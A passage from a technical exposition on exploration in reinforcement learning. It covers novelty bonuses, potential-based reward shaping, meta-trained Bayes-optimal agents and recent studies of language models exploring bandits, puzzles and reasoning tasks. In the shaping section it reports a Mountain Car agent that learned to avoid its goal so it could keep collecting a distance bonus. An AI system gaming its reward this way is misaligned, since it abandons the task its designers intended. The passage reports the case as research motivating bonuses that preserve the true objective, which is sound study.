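Deep reinforcement learning replaces exact visit counts with a measure of familiarity. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reviews several such methods. Some use pseudo-counts, which group similar states so that a visit to one lowers the bonus for the others. Random network distillation (Burda et al., 2018) trains a network to predict features of the current state and uses its prediction error as a bonus, which is small for states like those the agent has often seen. Other methods reward errors in predicting the next state.

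None of this preserves the PAC-MDP guarantee, because such an agent can violate each of the three conditions in Strehl and colleagues' theorem.

Optimism fails when similar states have different consequences. The β/√n bonus covers estimation errors because n counts samples of the same state-action pair. If an agent treats two similar doors as one, then after 10,000 trips through the left door, the bonus for the right door is a hundredth of what it was after the first trip, even though the agent has never opened it. If the reward is behind the right door, the agent may take poor steps forever.

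A deep agent doesn't meet the accuracy condition because it adjusts a network in small steps instead of solving a model, and nothing bounds the error that remains in its value estimates, even for familiar states.

Bounded learning fails when the environment never stops producing new observations. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent that receives a bonus for unpredictable observations finds a television that switches channels at random. The agent keeps watching because it can never predict the next picture. Random network distillation solves this problem if the television has only a few pictures, since they all become familiar, but an agent using it would still get stuck watching a television with endless new pictures.

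Even if an agent met all three conditions, its bound would be useless, because the worst-case number of poor steps grows with the number of states, which is 10³⁰ for the tiny images above. A useful guarantee would need an assumption about which states are similar, and the similarities a network learns may not satisfy it.

### Bonuses as a correction for ignored information

Lidayan and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation of why a bonus can still help an agent that lacks a guarantee. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and policy gradient methods choose actions as if their beliefs would never change. Like an agent that plans with the mean MDP, they ignore the value of the information an action could provide, and a bonus can restore some of that value.

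To make this precise, the paper splits the Bayes-optimal value of a situation into two parts. Let hₜ be the agent's history up to step t and h₀ its history at the start. Then

V∗(sₜ, hₜ) = [ V∗(sₜ, hₜ) − V∗(sₜ, h₀) ] + V∗(sₜ, h₀)

The term in brackets is the value of information, the extra return a Bayes-optimal agent expects from state sₜ because of what it has observed. The last term is the value of opportunity, what the state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Searching an empty part of a maze increases the value of information because less of the maze remains to be searched, but watching a noisy television doesn't, even if the pictures are surprising.

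The value of information also reflects whether the news is good or bad, so it can be negative. In the earlier example, one failure makes the Bayes-optimal agent give up on an unknown arm and lowers its expected return from at least 6.2 to 6, even though the agent now knows more.

A bonus can also do harm if the agent learns to collect it at the expense of the real reward. Lidayan and colleagues avoid this with bonuses of the form

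F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where φ is any score of the agent's situation and knowledge, such as the number of levers it has tried. When one adds up these bonuses over a discounted run, each φ(hₜ) appears once with a plus and once with a minus sign. Only −φ(h₀) remains, and the agent can't influence it. The bonus therefore changes when the agent receives encouragement, but not which learning algorithm has the highest expected return. The paper proves that only bonuses of this form are certain to leave Bayes-optimal behaviour unchanged in every problem.

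Therefore, no bonus of this form can make a perfect Bayesian planner PAC-MDP. In the example, a planner that maximises its return with the bonus included still stops trying the unknown arm after one failure. A bonus can make it try again only if it changes what is optimal under the agent's belief.

Ordinary deep agents learn a policy for one task and don't plan over beliefs. For these agents, Lidayan and colleagues also prove that if φ is bounded and never decreases during training, a policy that maximises return with the bonus is eventually within any chosen ε of the optimal policy.

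One test used Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. With a direct bonus for distance from the valley floor, the agent climbed further early on but then learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. With φ set to a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without a bonus, averaged over ten training runs. This result shows that the agent learns faster and keeps the right goal, which is a weaker property than the PAC-MDP limit on the number of poor steps.

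### Training on many tasks

Some agents learn to explore from training itself. In memory-based meta-learning, a designer repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a task from a fixed distribution.
2. Let a network with memory act in it for one episode, observing its own actions and rewards.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to increase its return.
4. Clear the memory and draw another task.

The network never observes which task it is in, so its actions can depend only on its history. Its average return over many sampled tasks is an estimate of J(L), the Bayesian objective, with the training distribution as the prior b₀. A policy that maximises this average is Bayes-optimal for that distribution by definition. Nobody has to write down a prior or program Bayes' rule. This argument, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues made in 2019, assumes that the network can represent the Bayes-optimal policy and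 that training finds it.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction on 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten tasks required predicting random outcomes, and the other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For every task, they trained ten LSTMs, networks with a built-in memory, from different starting points and compared them with the Bayesian solution over 500 episodes. Each bandit network trained for 100 million steps. For the bandits, they compared the reward earned, since several policies can be equally good.

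The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents, and all ten training runs converged on the same behaviour. The networks also handled episodes of 30 steps, longer than any they had trained on. Networks that had access to only the last few steps did much worse on many tasks.

The bandit comparison isn't quite exact, because the Bayesian agent chose arms by their Gittins indices, which are optimal for infinite runs. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, more than a third of the total discount weight in such a run falls after step 20, so the indices can lead the agent to explore more than is optimal in a 20-step episode.

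Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks compute in the same way as a Bayesian agent, which only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. A bandit network's memory holds 512 numbers, but at most four combinations of them accounted for 90 percent or more of the variation. The percentage was just as high in untrained networks, so it is little evidence of what training did. They found better evidence by translating a network's memory into the Bayesian agent's counts and letting the Bayesian agent choose from there, which gave nearly the same results as the network itself. Translation in the other direction often failed, probably because networks store unnecessary detail. For instance, a network may distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, which a Bayesian agent treats as the same evidence.

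A Bayes-optimal network should also sometimes abandon a good arm after early bad luck. This test averages reward over sampled tasks, so it can't reveal such failures in individual tasks.

Training can reduce exploration as well as teach it. Lidayan and colleagues trained networks on a bandit in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, with ten pulls per episode. The networks tried both arms too often at first and gradually learned to do so less. A bonus in the form above, with φ equal to the number of pulls of the first arm to give a reward, sped up this learning, and the networks still reached the optimal strategy. Giving them the same number directly as a reward made them stay with that arm even if it was the worse one. If the first pull succeeds, there is a 10 percent chance that it was a pull of the worse arm.

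The designer's choice of training tasks determines what the agent treats as possible. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls such agents "ambiguity-neutral", meaning they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. It therefore changes the training procedure and reports agents that respond to their own lack of knowledge. The issue matters most where a mistake is permanent. If the agent can recover from its errors in every training task, its implicit prior gives traps no probability, and it has no reason to be careful in a real environment that contains one.

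### Language models as bandit players

A language model can also adapt during a run, because its prompt can contain the history of its actions and rewards. But training a model to predict text doesn't maximise return over sampled tasks, so Ortega's argument is no reason to expect the model to explore Bayes-optimally.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits without further training. In the main test, one of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, for example by adding a hint to explore or by replacing the raw history with each arm's average reward.

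With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm altogether in more than 60 percent of 20 runs, each 500 pulls long. If each pull counts as an episode and ε is below 0.2, every pull of another arm is a mistake. An agent that never returned to the best arm in that share of runs would fail the PAC criterion for any δ below 0.6. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, averages computed outside the model and a request to reason step by step. It earned about as much reward as posterior sampling over 40 runs of 200 pulls, but the same prompt failed without the precomputed averages.

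These models date from 2023, and the result is best read as history. It doesn't show how well current models explore.

### Posterior sampling in words

A year later, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling instead of relying on a model to explore by itself. One model keeps a written description of what the agent knows and doesn't know. Another generates a specific environment consistent with that description, and a third acts as if that environment were real. After each episode, the first model revises the description. The prompts contain no instruction to explore.

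On the same five-armed bandit, this agent had lower regret over 100 pulls than ordinary posterior sampling, but only when the researchers raised the sampling model's temperature to 1.2, which made its output more random. At lower temperatures, the model tended to guess that the arm with the most successes so far was best, and the researchers expected the agent's regret to grow linearly in longer runs. They ran each setting only 20 times.

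In a three-state version of RiverSwim, regret grew almost linearly with GPT-4o, but with OpenAI's o1-mini it was about as low as for ordinary posterior sampling. With four states, the o1-mini version failed too. It kept assigning probability to transitions that don't exist in the environment, and the acting model often chose the small reward nearby even when the sampled environment was accurate.

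This explains why Osband and colleagues' regret bound doesn't apply. The bound requires samples from the exact belief, and a text that mentions a Dirichlet distribution may not change the way the distribution would. Arumugam and Griffiths expected better models to remove these errors, and their results with GPT-4o and then o1-mini support that expectation. They didn't test the stronger models released since.

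The method's main advantage is that it works on problems where a table of counts could not. Posterior sampling with GPT-4o had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents on a combination lock with 720 possible codes, where the agent had eight attempts and learned after each digit whether it was correct, misplaced or absent. In Wordle, where the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word, the best rival design did not significantly outperform it even with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

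In a customer-service task, the agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem. Its prior covered only the possible causes that GPT-4o had listed, and the list sometimes left out the true one. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as correct, the agent did far better than the other designs.

Arumugam and Griffiths also tried a smaller version of the earlier lever example, in which one extra action reveals which of ten arms gives a reward. As expected, their posterior-sampling agent didn't use that action. They built another agent that uses language models to estimate how much reward each action gives up and how much it reveals, and weighs the two. This agent took the revealing action first and played the rewarding arm afterward, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. It also opened the combination lock in fewer attempts. Because it considers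 only what it will learn in the next step, it could still miss information that takes several steps to reach.

### Training language models to explore

Other researchers change the training objective. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayes-adaptive MDP to mathematical reasoning, where exploring means trying one approach, noticing that it fails and switching to another. They argue that conventional training gives a model no incentive to explore this way, because it can score perfectly by memorising the answers to its training problems.

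One example of the benefit of adapting to feedback is a tree whose four end points are equally likely to hold the correct answer. A policy that ignores feedback finds it with probability 1/4. An adaptive policy checks one end point after another and always finds it. The number of end points doubles with each added level, so the advantage grows exponentially with the tree's depth. However, the agent in this example receives immediate feedback on whether an end point is right and no penalty for wrong attempts. A model solving a maths problem receives no such feedback and has to estimate whether its approach is working.

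The training method, BARL, starts by sampling five solutions to a problem. Each solution's answer, along with the correct answer, defines a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. BARL then scores each reasoning step by its weighted average value across these hypotheses. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model assigns its answer a high probability and if it fits the progress observed so far, meaning increases in the model's probability of giving the correct answer.

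In a toy task, the agent had to produce the same symbol three times in a row. It trained on two symbols and was tested on a third. With conventional training, the agent memorised the two solutions, while with BARL it learned to keep trying new combinations. BARL's formula here gives a value of 1 to any combination the agent hasn't tried yet and 0 to a repeat, which is effectively a novelty bonus.

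The table shows percentage accuracy on four sets of maths problems, averaged over three training runs. GRPO is a standard method that rewards correct final answers, and the progress method adds a reward for each step that makes the correct answer more likely.

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
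| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL leads the better of the other two methods by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and for the Llama model the gap is no larger than the typical variation between runs. But in tests on the smallest model, BARL needed up to 50 percent fewer tokens (pieces of text) than GRPO to solve problems. Models that reflected more often weren't more accurate, which suggests that BARL makes exploration more efficient rather than more frequent.

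*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the meta-training that Mikulik and colleagues studied. Its method, LaMer, gives a language model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection and keeps it in its prompt with the record of the attempt. Training maximises the return over all the attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 for each further one, so a failed first attempt can increase the total return if it reveals something useful for later attempts.

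The experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared LaMer with the best of four conventional reinforcement learning methods, using the same number of attempts per training update. The tasks were Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes into place; the game MineSweeper; and Webshop, which simulates online shopping. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | First attempt, conventional | First attempt, LaMer | Within three, conventional | Within three, LaMer |
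|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, where the model can't see everything at the start, LaMer does worse than the conventional method on the first attempt but much better over three. A Bayes-optimal agent would consider the same exchange, giving up some reward now for information it can still use. LaMer stays ahead in MineSweeper even with the training discount, averaging 0.60 to the conventional method's 0.54 when a success counts 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the gain there probably comes more from learning from mistakes than from gathering hidden information.

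Jiang and colleagues don't compare LaMer with a Bayes-optimal policy, which would be very hard to compute for tasks of this size, so how close it comes to that standard is unknown. They did test it on chores outside its training distribution. After training on four other kinds of household chores in a text-based simulator, LaMer succeeded in 81 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58 percent for conventional training. For tasks that involved placing two objects, the rates were 50 and 36 percent. Both were variations on familiar chores in the same simulator, so the training tasks were still a reasonable prior for them.
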